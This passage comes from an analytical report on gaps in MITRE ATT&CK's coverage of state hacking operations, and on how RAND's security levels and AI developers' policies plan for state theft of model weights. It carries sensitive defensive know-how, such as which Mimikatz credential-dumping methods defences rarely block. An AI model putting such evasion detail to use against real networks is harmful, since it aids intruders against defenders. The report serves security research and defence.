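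Organisations are still finding BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network appliances, in this way. Google Cloud reports that Mandiant has handled BRICKSTORM intrusions since March 2025, mainly at law firms, technology and software companies, and outsourcing companies. Google attributes them to UNC5221 and related groups that it suspects are linked to China. It released a tool with its findings to help organisations search for the malware. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant told reporters, including CyberScoop, that many organisations would find past or active intrusions. According to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*, Google expected companies to keep finding traces for at least two years.

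The first public report of an operation makes other victims more likely to detect it, because thousands of organisations can then run the same search instead of having to recognise strange behaviour without knowing what to look for. A sudden rise in known victims may therefore mean that the first report was good, even if the intruders have become less active.

Four of these six operations stayed out of the public record for about four years or more. The discovery of at least four of the six depended on an accident, a leak or a victim that was itself a security company. The earlier model uses an average chance of detection, so it doesn't show this difference between victims. A state that avoids security companies may have a much better chance of staying hidden than one that attacks them.

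### What ATT&CK listed at exposure

ATT&CK can cover an operation's methods without listing the operation itself. The table separates the methods that ATT&CK already covered when each case became public from those that MITRE seems to have added later. For fast16, the table treats the 2026 explanation as the point when the case became public, because MITRE could not record any behaviour from the leaked name alone.

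| Case | Central methods already listed | Apparently added later |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | None, because ATT&CK was not yet public | Altered firmware, hidden file systems, malware locked to one machine |
| fast16 | Spreading through network shares, installing Windows services, looking for security products, manipulating data | None evident |
| SolarWinds | Compromised software updates and most of the later steps | Forged log-in tokens |
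| Operation Triangulation | General spying functions, such as recording through the microphone | None evident |
| Volt Typhoon | Use of valid accounts and the victim's own tools | None evident |
| BRICKSTORM | Web traffic as cover, proxies, file deletion, imitation of legitimate programs | Separate entries for delayed execution and for preventing command logging |

Equation is an extreme case because Kaspersky published its report three months before ATT&CK's first public release. The group's profile, MITRE's *Equation* (2017), now lists four techniques. Three are sub-techniques, a level MITRE introduced in 2020. The catalogue may have covered the same behaviour earlier under broader entries.

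One of the three, environmental keying, helps explain why finding a file may not be enough. Equation's most advanced malware derived an encryption key from an identifier on the victim's computer, so a researcher who had the file but not the identifier couldn't decrypt the next stage. That stage could therefore be in a malware collection without anyone being able to describe what it did.

ATT&CK did much better with SolarWinds. Recorded Future (2020) matched the intruders' behaviour to 25 techniques and 14 sub-techniques within weeks of the exposure. These 39 matches show that a defender could have read about most of the known steps beforehand. They don't measure how much behaviour the catalogue lacked, because an analyst who starts from existing techniques can only find matches among them.

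The main exception was forging log-ins. Many organisations have one server that signs a digital token for each user, which cloud services accept as proof of identity. An intruder who steals the server's signing certificate can make a token for any user, without that person's password or second factor. Google Cloud lists this first among five methods that Mandiant saw the SolarWinds intruders and others use to get into Microsoft 365.

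ATT&CK now has a sub-technique for forged tokens. Securonix, a security company whose researcher contributed to the entry, links it to the SolarWinds breach and calls the method a central part of the attack on SolarWinds customers, so MITRE probably added the entry in response to the breach. A security team that had worked through every ATT&CK technique in the summer of 2020 would have read about compromised updates but probably not about forged tokens.

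Defenders missed some of Volt Typhoon's intrusions for five years even though they knew the methods, so the case doesn't depend on a missing technique. CISA stresses the group's use of valid accounts and living off the land, and Strom and colleagues had already discussed log-ins with valid accounts in their paper on ATT&CK's design. The case leaves open whether better coverage of such methods would be enough.

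MITRE's *BRICKSTORM* (2026) lists 25 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them long familiar. Delay Execution and Prevent Command History Logging have much higher ID numbers than the entry for forged tokens, which suggests that MITRE created them years after SolarWinds. The behaviour may be older than the entries, though, since MITRE reorganised its evasion techniques in April 2026. One copy of BRICKSTORM waited until a preset date months ahead to contact its operators. ATT&CK records that as a delay, but defenders also need to know that the delay can outlast an investigation.

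General techniques can also hide what was new about an operation. ATT&CK's data manipulation technique includes many kinds of sabotage, so it can cover fast16 without mentioning engineering software or small calculation errors. In Operation Triangulation, the intruders' most valuable methods were exploits that worked without any action by the phone's owner. Kaspersky points out that such attacks chain several exploits together, and finding one often doesn't lead researchers to the others or to the spyware. ATT&CK can list the general method even when nobody outside the operation knows how to carry it out.

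### From exposure to an ATT&CK entry

Publication doesn't put an operation into ATT&CK immediately. The next table gives creation dates for four entries connected with these cases.

| Entry | First known use | Public exposure | Entry created | Delay after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation, group | 2001 | February 2015 | 31 May 2017 | Up to 27 months |
| Component Firmware, sub-technique | 2010 | February 2015 | 19 December 2019 | Up to 58 months |
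| Operation Triangulation, campaign | January 2019 | June 2023 | 28 March 2025 | About 22 months |
| BRICKSTORM, software | 2023 | April 2024 | 16 April 2026 | 24 months |

The first two delays are upper limits. Many of ATT&CK's early entries share Equation's creation date, probably because MITRE moved them into a new format together, so the group's page may be older than that date. MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) gives the date for the firmware entry, which may have replaced an earlier technique when MITRE introduced sub-techniques. The date of first use is also approximate because it comes from a timestamp in the oldest firmware module Kaspersky recovered, and developers can falsify timestamps.

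Y-Security's *C0054 Operation Triangulation* (2025), a copy of MITRE's entry, gives the campaign's start as January 2019, more than six years before MITRE created the page. The operation was hidden for about four and a half of those years, so secrecy caused most of the delay. The start date is less reliable than the dates of the operation's exposure and the page's creation.

For BRICKSTORM, most of the known delay came after discovery. A lack of contact with the malware is unlikely to explain this, because SecurityWeek reports that UNC5221 had used it in a 2023 attack on MITRE itself. MITRE's staff may have wanted better public evidence, or had other priorities. Google published a detailed report in September 2025, and the software entry followed about seven months later.

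Another mobile campaign suggests that MITRE can know about a report long before it adds an entry. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Mobile ATT&CK Changelog* shows that version 15, in April 2024, added a campaign in which the group PROMETHIUM attacked Android users. The source is a report from January 2023, and MITRE's reference lists a retrieval date in that same month, 15 months before the campaign page appeared.

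MITRE's release schedule adds a smaller delay. According to MITRE's *Version History*, recent major versions have come out every April and October, and the smaller releases in between don't usually contain new content. Findings from a report published just after one release normally can't appear in ATT&CK until the next, about six months later. A page's creation date can also fall a few weeks before its publication. For example, MITRE created the BRICKSTORM page on 16 April 2026 and released version 19 on 28 April.

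ATT&CK may cover an operation that has no campaign page. It had no campaign entries until October 2022, almost two years after the exposure of SolarWinds, but MITRE could already record the intruders' behaviour under groups, software and techniques. In *SolarWinds Compromise (C0024)*, MITRE now attributes the campaign's techniques to APT29. Triangulation, by contrast, has a campaign page but no group, because MITRE describes the actors as unidentified, so someone who looked only at group profiles would miss it.

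These delays matter most to organisations that wait for ATT&CK before they act. The original reports were available much sooner, and a defender who read Google's account of BRICKSTORM in September 2025 didn't need to wait until the following April. But reading the reports can't make up for the years before the operations were exposed.

### Why the durations are hard to generalise

The six cases show that long gaps occur, but not how common they are. The sample includes only operations that were eventually exposed and favours those that had been hidden for a long time, so an average of the six durations would mostly reflect the choice of cases. Mandiant's median duration of 122 days for espionage cases is a better guide to the intrusions its investigators find.

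Operations not yet exposed bias the observed durations in the other direction. Suppose a state has started ten operations every year since 2010, and that five of each ten surface after one year and five after twenty. In 2026, a researcher with a complete list of exposed operations would know of 80, all exposed after one year, and would calculate an average of one year. The true average would be ten and a half years, but none of the long operations would surface until 2030.

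The recorded start dates are probably too late, which also makes the recorded periods too short. Investigators can date an operation only to its oldest surviving trace, and some traces disappear. Equation's malware could remove itself, and the Triangulation malware didn't survive a restart, although Kaspersky found signs that the operators reinfected some phones after restarts. Volt Typhoon's start date was revised to an earlier one after investigators found older evidence.

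Exposure may not end an operation either. ThreatCluster's *Operation Triangulation*, a collection of security headlines, reports that in March 2026 Kaspersky identified an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna as an updated version of the Triangulation framework. According to another headline in the collection, the kit contains 23 exploits, and the summary under that headline mentions various threat actors. Headlines are weak evidence, but if these are accurate, somebody continued to develop the framework out of public view, and others may have obtained it.

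The length of time an operation stays hidden is not a good measure of its operators' skill, because it also depends on how many victims could discover it. If each victim independently has a 1% chance of noticing an operation in a year, an operation against 100 victims has a 63% chance of being discovered that year. The SolarWinds update went to many networks, including those of security companies. This may help explain why that operation surfaced after nine months, while Volt Typhoon's simpler methods kept some of its intrusions hidden for five years.

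The actors behind the six cases probably differ a good deal in capability. Equation has the strongest claim to the top tier, since Kaspersky called it the most advanced group it had seen and thought its firmware method was beyond the abilities of most other advanced groups. Fast16 and Operation Triangulation also required rare expertise, though the tools are weaker evidence of their users' wider resources. The SolarWinds intruders combined a difficult supply-chain attack with BEACON, a commercial backdoor that many criminals have used.

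Links to China alone do not place Volt Typhoon or the groups that use BRICKSTORM in the top tier. MITRE connects BRICKSTORM with five separately named actors. Some of those names may overlap, but a state would be unlikely to share its most closely guarded tool so widely. If groups below the top tier can keep their access for a year or more, the most capable teams can probably stay hidden at least as long when they choose their victims carefully.

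## Whether known techniques cover unseen operations

The operations in the previous section mostly used known methods, even though the operations themselves were new to the public. ATT&CK already covered nearly everything investigators saw the SolarWinds intruders do, and Volt Typhoon stayed hidden using methods defenders knew well. This is the best reason to rely on the catalogue despite its gaps. Techniques are general, so an operation nobody has seen will probably be a new combination of known techniques.

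### The argument from generality

Anyone who steals data from a network has to get in, look around, obtain access rights, reach the data and get it out. Operating systems and networks allow a limited number of ways to do each. A state can write better tools than a criminal can, but those tools have to run on the same Windows machines and use the same kinds of account.

Rob Joyce's 2016 talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, is a rare first-hand account of how a top-tier state works. Joyce, then head of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks, told a security conference what would make his job harder. Schneier's *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* lists the talk's six phases of an intrusion: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, establishing persistence, installing tools, moving laterally, and collecting and exploiting data. ATT&CK has tactics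 with nearly the same names for most of these, but this only mildly supports the argument, because almost any intrusion would fit such broad headings.

Joyce's remarks on zero-day exploits are more useful. The Register (2016) quotes him as saying that many people think states depend on zero-days, "but it's not that common". He said persistence and focus are enough to get into a big corporate network without one, because so many other ways in are easier and less risky, such as a known flaw that the victim hasn't patched.

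ATT&CK's description of Equation, the group linked to the NSA, is quite different and mentions zero-day exploits and altered firmware. Both accounts could be accurate, since companies prefer to write about unusual operations and the group's other work may have been more ordinary. If so, the catalogue covers more of what top-tier states do than the short profiles of their groups suggest.

Joyce's remarks warrant caution because he was a serving official, he spoke ten years ago, and the press accounts give no figures. Schneier asked why the NSA had put him on stage. The NSA may plausibly have wanted to help American companies keep out other states, but Joyce is unlikely to have described his unit's best methods in public. "Not that common" is also consistent with using zero-days against the few targets that matter most.

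His claim also depends on how well the target defends itself. A state uses easy methods where they work, but if an organisation patches promptly and protects its passwords, the state must either give up or use methods that take more resources. Evidence about what states usually do comes largely from networks where the easy methods worked, so it is a weaker guide to what they would do against a well-defended network.

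The best source on the use of stolen credentials and legitimate tools is the February 2024 joint advisory on Volt Typhoon from CISA and its partners. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), which also published it, says the group adapts its methods to each victim but typically follows the same pattern. This is what one would expect if the argument from generality is correct.

ATT&CK records some ordinary intrusion methods that don't take rare skill. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Volt Typhoon (G1017)*, the intruders listed accounts with "net user" and looked up the network's administrators with "net group", two commands that come with Windows. *Volt Typhoon* also reports that they saved a copy of a network's account database in Windows's folder for temporary files.

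However, Volt Typhoon may not belong to the top tier of threat groups, and some of its victims were small organisations with limited defences. Evidence about the group is also limited. When Microsoft named the group, it acknowledged that it lacked visibility into other parts of the group's activity. Slowik (2024), a threat analyst, told a conference that only a handful of public reports and analyses existed.

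A defender doesn't need to recognise every step of an operation to detect it. Suppose an intrusion has 15 steps, one of which uses a method that nobody has recorded. If the defender has an independent 30% chance of noticing each of the other 14, the chance of noticing at least one is over 99%. At 3% per step, it falls to 35%. The steps aren't really independent, since an intruder with a genuine administrator's account may look normal at every one. A few missing techniques therefore matter less than how well defenders can detect the listed ones.

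### Known techniques, unknown procedures

A technique can include many procedures, and detection rules have to recognise what happens on a particular machine. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) proposes counting "implementations", a level between techniques and procedures. Two implementations of a technique reach the same result through different interactions with the system.

Feffer's example is the scheduled task, a job that Windows runs at a set time. An intruder can create one with PowerShell, with a built-in program called schtasks.exe, from a definition in an XML file, or by directly editing the Registry, where Windows keeps its settings. A rule that detects only schtasks.exe would miss an intruder who edits the Registry. If a technique has eight known implementations and a defender's rules can detect two, Feffer scores it 2/8, whereas many organisations would colour it green on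 a chart and call it covered.

Tests by the security company Picus show how much the choice of procedure can matter. Picus ran more than 338 million attack simulations on working networks in the first half of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026). Some simulations used Mimikatz, the password-stealing tool from the APT28 example, in three ways.

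| Where Mimikatz looked for credentials | Share of attempts that defences blocked |
|---|---|
| LSASS memory | 94% |
| Other places in memory | 17% |
| The local Registry | 3% |

All three are forms of OS Credential Dumping. A security team that marked the technique as covered because of the first result would be badly wrong about the other two. The team could avoid part of this error by recording coverage for each sub-technique, since ATT&CK lists LSASS Memory separately. But even the 94% applies only to one known build of Mimikatz. Recompiling the program changes the fingerprint that many products look for. ATT&CK covers such changes in a separate entry, so a team that tests only against the LSASS Memory entry could overlook them.

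Picus sells this kind of testing and benefits when customers worry about gaps. This incentive might affect the overall level of its results, but it is less likely to explain such a large difference between three uses of one tool.

The most detailed study of how security products use ATT&CK found similar problems. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), Virkud, Inam and colleagues collected 2,251 detection rules, each with at least one ATT&CK label, from three commercial products in October 2022.

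| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Share of 191 techniques with at least one rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Share when counting only high-risk rules | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

Analysts are unlikely to prioritize an alert from a low-scoring rule, and many such rules also fire on legitimate activity. A product can therefore have a rule for a technique and still be of little help when an intruder uses that technique.

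Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues read MITRE's descriptions to find out why. They judged the suggested detection methods ineffective for 21 of the 53, and MITRE had said the same about 14 of those. Others involved systems or websites that software on a laptop can't monitor. The researchers concluded that large parts of ATT&CK are unsuitable for endpoint rules, so a product with 100% coverage might well be worse than one with 50%, because full coverage would require many unreliable rules.

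In October 2025 MITRE replaced the detection advice in its technique entries with more structured guidance, which may have improved the suggestions for some of the 21.

The products also often labeled the same threat with different techniques. The researchers found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a software flaw, that were named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label. The labels matched completely for only one threat. For the criminal group FIN7, the three products used 14 different techniques in total and had none in common.

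Rules with different ATT&CK labels can detect nearly the same thing. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for certain uses of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. The rules were almost identical, but Elastic filed its rule under Command and Control, while Splunk filed its rule under Exfiltration, the tactic for getting stolen data out. A company that owned one product could therefore buy the other and fill in another square on its ATT&CK chart while detecting almost nothing new.

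In a 2026 case study, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined 144 rules for Windows security logs from Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that anyone can contribute to. It found that ATT&CK labels alone did not show how deep or how good the coverage was.

A second case study applied the same approach to Volt Typhoon's behaviour. High technique coverage hid the rules' failure to detect some implementations of those techniques, as well as weaknesses in robustness (how hard a rule is to evade) and precision (how well it separates an intruder's activity from normal use). Both studies concern Windows, so sensors elsewhere on a network might fill some of the gaps. The studies still help explain how a group could use familiar techniques and stay hidden for years.

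Counting implementations is better than counting techniques, but it also depends on what has been made public. Feffer and her colleagues built their list from ATT&CK's entries and from Atomic Red Team, a public set of small tests that imitate attacks. A defender who scored 8/8 could detect every implementation on the list, but a state's engineers may know one that isn't on it.

Defenders can sometimes detect a procedure that nobody has described. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* ranks detection rules by what they depend on. Rules that depend on a particular tool rank low, and those that depend on something essential to the technique rank highest. If every way of creating a scheduled task changes the same part of the Registry, a rule that watches for that change will also catch a method new to the defender.

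Legitimate software also creates scheduled tasks, so this rule would produce many false alarms. Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025), in *Ambiguous Techniques*, discuss techniques whose traces don't reveal whether the user means harm. They write that adversaries know about this difficulty and exploit it by living off the land. Cunningham was once an operator in the unit that Joyce led, so he has some basis for this claim.

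Their solution is to add context about who is acting, when, on which system, and what else is happening. One person checking a machine's network settings means little, but an analyst has more reason to look if the same account also searches for shared files and lists the administrators. Cunningham (2026) later described which logs this requires and how to score confidence in the result. He also asked defenders to try the method and report how their false alarms and missed detections changed, so it is too early to say how well it works against a careful intruder.

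### Routes that fit the catalogue poorly

A state can also obtain information with little or no network intrusion. The research organisation RAND includes several such methods in its list of ways to steal an AI model's weights, and ATT&CK has entries for some of them. The table relies on entries that have been in ATT&CK for years, so recent additions may have narrowed some of the gaps.

| Route | Where it fits in ATT&CK | What has no clear place |
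|---|---|---|
| Hardware tampering | Hardware Additions, Component Firmware, and a sub-technique for tampering before delivery | Little at the level of general methods |
| Physical access | Hardware Additions and several techniques for removable media | Getting into the building |
| Emissions | No dedicated technique | Reading the signals that equipment gives off |
| Recruited staff | Valid Accounts, once the person logs in | Persuading, paying or threatening the person |
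| Compromised suppliers | Supply Chain Compromise and Trusted Relationship | Little at the level of general methods |

Compromised suppliers are the best documented of the five, largely because of cases such as SolarWinds. A defender can read about the general method and several real examples. But the customer sees only the end of the operation, when a malicious update arrives from the usual server with the usual signature. Most of the earlier evidence is on the supplier's network.

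ATT&CK lists hardware tampering too, but defenders have fewer ways to detect it. None of the three products in Virkud and colleagues' study had a rule for Hardware Additions, in which an intruder connects a device to a computer or network. The researchers thought endpoint software couldn't detect such low-level activity. The products also lacked rules for three techniques involving removable media such as USB sticks. States use such media. Stuxnet spread on USB sticks, and The Register reported that Joyce's talk covered ways into systems with no network connection.

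The clearest omission is eavesdropping on emissions. A computer's screen, cables and processor give off faint signals, and someone nearby with the right equipment can sometimes use them to work out what the machine is displaying or processing. This adds nothing to the victim's logs, and MITRE now excludes laboratory demonstrations, so the method's absence from the catalogue is almost no evidence about how often states use it.

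ATT&CK can record that a recruited employee logged in and copied a file, but other employees do the same every day. The context that Feffer and colleagues recommend may not help, because the person, the time and the system could all be normal. Mandiant's cases of North Koreans who obtained IT jobs under false identities show that at least one state uses employment to gain access to organizations.

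An insider also shortens the operation. In the earlier example, a defender had 14 chances to notice a known technique. An employee who already has access to the data doesn't need to break in, steal a password or move between machines, and might need only three steps. If the defender has a 30% chance of noticing each step, the chance of noticing at least one falls from over 99% to 66%. With a 3% chance per step, it falls from 35% to 9%. Physical access and a compromised supplier can have a similar effect. These routes may be a small part of what states do, but they weaken the assumption that an intruder must use many known techniques to reach the target.

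### What remains useful against a top-tier state

A defender can still use the list of techniques to ask what would happen to a network if an intruder had a valid password or could run commands on a certain server. The answers don't depend on which state is attacking or which tool it uses.

The list of known techniques is most reliable as a basis for controls that work without recognising the intruder. MITRE's *Dark Reading* summarises the case of Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, an American utility that Volt Typhoon entered through a year-old firewall flaw. The intruders remained undetected for over 300 days, but the utility had separated its office network from the one that runs its equipment, which kept them out of the latter. The case shows that a control can work when detection fails, though one case can't show how often such a barrier would stop a team that was more capable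 or tried harder.

Defending against common techniques is also worthwhile if Joyce is right about what states prefer. An organisation that leaves easy ways in allows a top-tier state to save its rare methods for other targets. Closing those easy ways in makes the operation require more resources and may force the intruders to take more risks, even if ATT&CK is incomplete.

A coverage percentage is much less useful. IBTimes UK reports that Joyce warned against taking comfort from a test in which 97 things pass and "three esoteric things fail", because states will look for those three. The percentage counts every weakness equally, but a determined attacker chooses which one to exploit. It is more informative about criminals who try many victims and move on when one proves difficult.

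The percentages may also overstate how well an organisation detects known techniques. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports that the security company Conifers reviewed 14,652 detections and found that 47% of those in the average organisation needed attention. Some had lost the data they depended on or contained conditions that could never be true, yet they still appeared as deployed. The 47% also includes duplicates and rules that fire too often, so it overstates the share that would miss an attack. Conifers also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a remedy. Even so, an organisation that hasn't tested its rules can't assume that a technique marked green on its coverage map has a working rule.

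MITRE does not encourage people to treat coverage as a measure of safety. Its staff told Virkud and colleagues that the most common misconception they encountered was that ATT&CK is a complete summary of attack methods. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

For the same reasons, the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a group is absent. If a defender has rules for every technique in Volt Typhoon's profile and none of them fires, the group may be absent, or it may be implementing a technique in a way the rules don't detect. For a top-tier state, whose profile may be missing or very short, the lack of alerts is even weaker evidence.

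ATT&CK also does not describe which accounts, machines and connections are normal on a particular network. Fortune (2016) quotes Joyce as saying that the key to his unit's success was "knowing that network better than the people who set it up".

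## What AI developers' security requirements assume about the most capable states

An AI developer that wants to protect its model weights from a state must make assumptions about what that state can do. ATT&CK's profiles of the most capable groups are short and provide little evidence for those assumptions. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) relies partly on expert judgement to estimate these capabilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since used the report's security levels in their safety policies.

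### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each category has a matching security level.

| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
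| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

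RAND's OC categories describe operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the few operations those states care about most. A developer that can stop a state's OC4 operations could therefore still lose its model weights if that state made stealing them a priority.

The small number of OC5 operations is another reason the public record has so little on them. Suppose a state runs 100 OC4 operations and five OC5 operations a year, and each has a 1% chance of ending in a published report. Readers would see, on average, one report a year on OC4 operations and one every 20 years on OC5 operations, even if the OC5 operations were no stealthier.

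RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, its highest security level, than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the matching attackers, or most of them, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could reach SL5 yet and that developing and deploying the necessary measures might take about five years.

Its analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing weights covertly. A developer would have a much harder task if its own government were willing to act against companies on its soil.

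### How RAND chose and scored attack methods

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. The researchers drew them from published sources and from interviews with 32 experts, and included a vector on any of three grounds:

- They found evidence that somebody had used it successfully in the real world.
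- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to be used.
- Several experts testified that real uses existed, although there was no public evidence.

The third ground allows RAND to use confidential knowledge that MITRE would keep out of a group's profile. But RAND needed this ground for only a few advanced vectors, and says that attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 vectors in real environments. The list therefore depends more on the public record than the interviews might suggest. RAND also assumes that there are vectors its experts don't know about.

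The scores depend more on expert judgement. RAND estimated, in steps of 20 percentage points, the chance that a single operation by each category of attacker could carry out each vector. The table gives a few of the results.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Access to zero-days at scale | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
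| Digital access to networks cut off from the internet | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Side channels, including leaked emissions | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Placing a candidate in a job at the company | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

Across all 38 vectors, OC3 attackers get the highest score on two, OC4 on nine and OC5 on 20. The scores assume an average technology company with SL1 security, plus the particular defence the vector is meant to defeat, so they aren't the chances of stealing weights from a leading AI company. A vector also counts as successful if it only contributes to a theft. A theft that required three independent steps, each with a 50% chance, would succeed about one time in eight.

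RAND gives nine vectors the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 and a higher one for OC4 or OC5, although it counts eight in its text. Four of the nine are physical, such as an armed break-in, and two work through people or pressure on the organisation. The other three are side channels, backdoors planted in access-control products, and extracting a model by querying it. In RAND's scores, states therefore differ from criminals mostly in the kind of activity that ATT&CK covers least well.

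RAND's stated reasons for not basing its list on ATT&CK are different. Its researchers consulted ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, the counterpart catalogue for attacks on AI systems, and both influenced the list. They chose a different structure to focus on weight theft and to spare readers outside the security industry the extra terminology.

### What expert judgement adds and costs

A developer could instead derive its requirements from ATT&CK. It would pick the groups most likely to attack it, collect the techniques in their profiles, and find a defence for each. Anybody could check the result by following MITRE's references. But the method would produce long lists of requirements for well-documented groups and very short ones for groups such as Equation, even though these are the attackers the developer fears most.

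Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. This is unusually direct evidence of reporting bias for these states. It may also avoid some of the visibility bias, because officials can know about their own government's operations even when the victims didn't notice them. But RAND interviewed only six people from national security agencies and gives no counts, so readers can't tell how large the unpublished majority is or what kinds of attacks it includes.

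One published number supports them. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. None of the ATT&CK groups counted earlier is described as American. The number doesn't show how advanced the operations were, but it's a rare count of the operations a state carried out rather than those its victims found.

RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and how frequent advanced attacks are. This follows if advanced operations are harder to detect, which is very likely. RAND's supporting claim that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery is weaker, because it cites a study of zero-day vulnerabilities, and how long a software flaw stays secret is different from how long an intrusion lasts. Mandiant's median for detected espionage cases was only 122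 days.

The main drawback of RAND's method is that outsiders can't check the scores. Each is a rough average of opinions, with no indication of the spread. A middling score could mean that everybody thought an attack about as likely to work as not, or that half the experts thought it easy and the other half impossible. This matters most for OC4 and OC5, where the experts disagreed most, particularly over side channels and zero-days at scale. Some thought SL3 defences would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

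Most experts also commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Eighteen of the 32 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. That experience is more useful for judging what a developer can implement than for judging what an intelligence agency can do.

RAND's handling of public evidence may push the scores up. RAND disregarded any opinion that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that criminals can't do something they have done several times. This is sensible, but public cases can only refute claims that an attack is infeasible. A claim that a state can do something is almost impossible to refute, because a lack of known cases may only mean that nobody noticed them. If some experts exaggerated what states can do, RAND would therefore have had little basis for disregarding their opinions.

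Small changes in the scores can affect the requirements. RAND generally puts a defence against a vector at the lowest security level where the matching attackers have more than a 20% chance of success. Candidate placement is below that threshold for OC3, so defences against it start at SL4. Yet placing one of the North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases probably costs far less than an OC4 operation. These cases don't prove the OC3 score wrong, because North Korea, as a state, can supply things that a criminal group can't. But they are a useful public check on the experts' scores, because they suggest that a developer shouldn't wait until SL4 to think about false applicants.

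RAND draws on expert judgement, so it can include more of what the best attackers do than ATT&CK can, but readers have to trust experts they can't question. For OC1 to OC3, the experts largely agreed and there are many published cases, so a developer has little need to choose between expert judgement and published cases. At OC5, a developer has no alternative to expert judgement that it can check.

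RAND also allows for attack methods that neither its experts nor the public know about. From SL3 upwards, it tells developers to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. It asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker is less likely to get through with one unknown method. The doubling is a reasonable rule of thumb, but RAND doesn't derive it from data.

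### Work on SL5 since 2024

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on the RAND report, calls for a national effort to reach SL5. A separate task force, founded in March 2025, has begun to turn SL5 into a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with over 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders and chip suppliers. The task force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

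The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts RAND's idea of the attacker almost unchanged, as an institution with extensive resources, state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is public. Its 43 controls are written as an adaptation of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. They concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers must plan those years ahead to be ready by 2028 or 2029. It is still unclear whether anybody can secure long-distance links between data centres against such an attacker.

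Leading developers started some way below SL5. In *Security*, a talk in May 2025, a co-leader of the task force estimated that most had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few beginning on SL4. This was one person's impression, and companies may have improved since.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It keeps the five attacker categories and lists 44 attack vectors, most of them from the 2024 report. The researchers consulted 20 experts at a workshop in May 2025, half of them remotely and in their own time. Because the study reuses so much of the earlier framework, it doesn't independently confirm the 2024 report.

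Its scores also can't be compared directly with those in the other RAND report. The experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale. A score of 3 therefore probably reflects a split among the experts rather than a probability of about a half, which makes disagreement easier to see.

### Which attackers developers say they plan for

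Anthropic has changed which attackers its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard covers. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards for models that could help people make weapons capable of mass harm. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic tested ASL-3 security by asking whether the model's weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the scope further by excluding sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. The previous wording had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

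Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published the same month, announced Claude Opus 4 as the first model deployed with ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 is different from RAND's similarly named SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the model's safeguards generally) than through theft. This reasoning did not depend on how often insiders steal weights. It is a fair argument about the weapons risk, but it has little bearing on a state that wants the model for its own use.

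The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The table covers the three capability thresholds for which the policy discusses weight theft.

| What the model can do | Thieves covered by the industry recommendation | Security recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
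|---|---|---|---|
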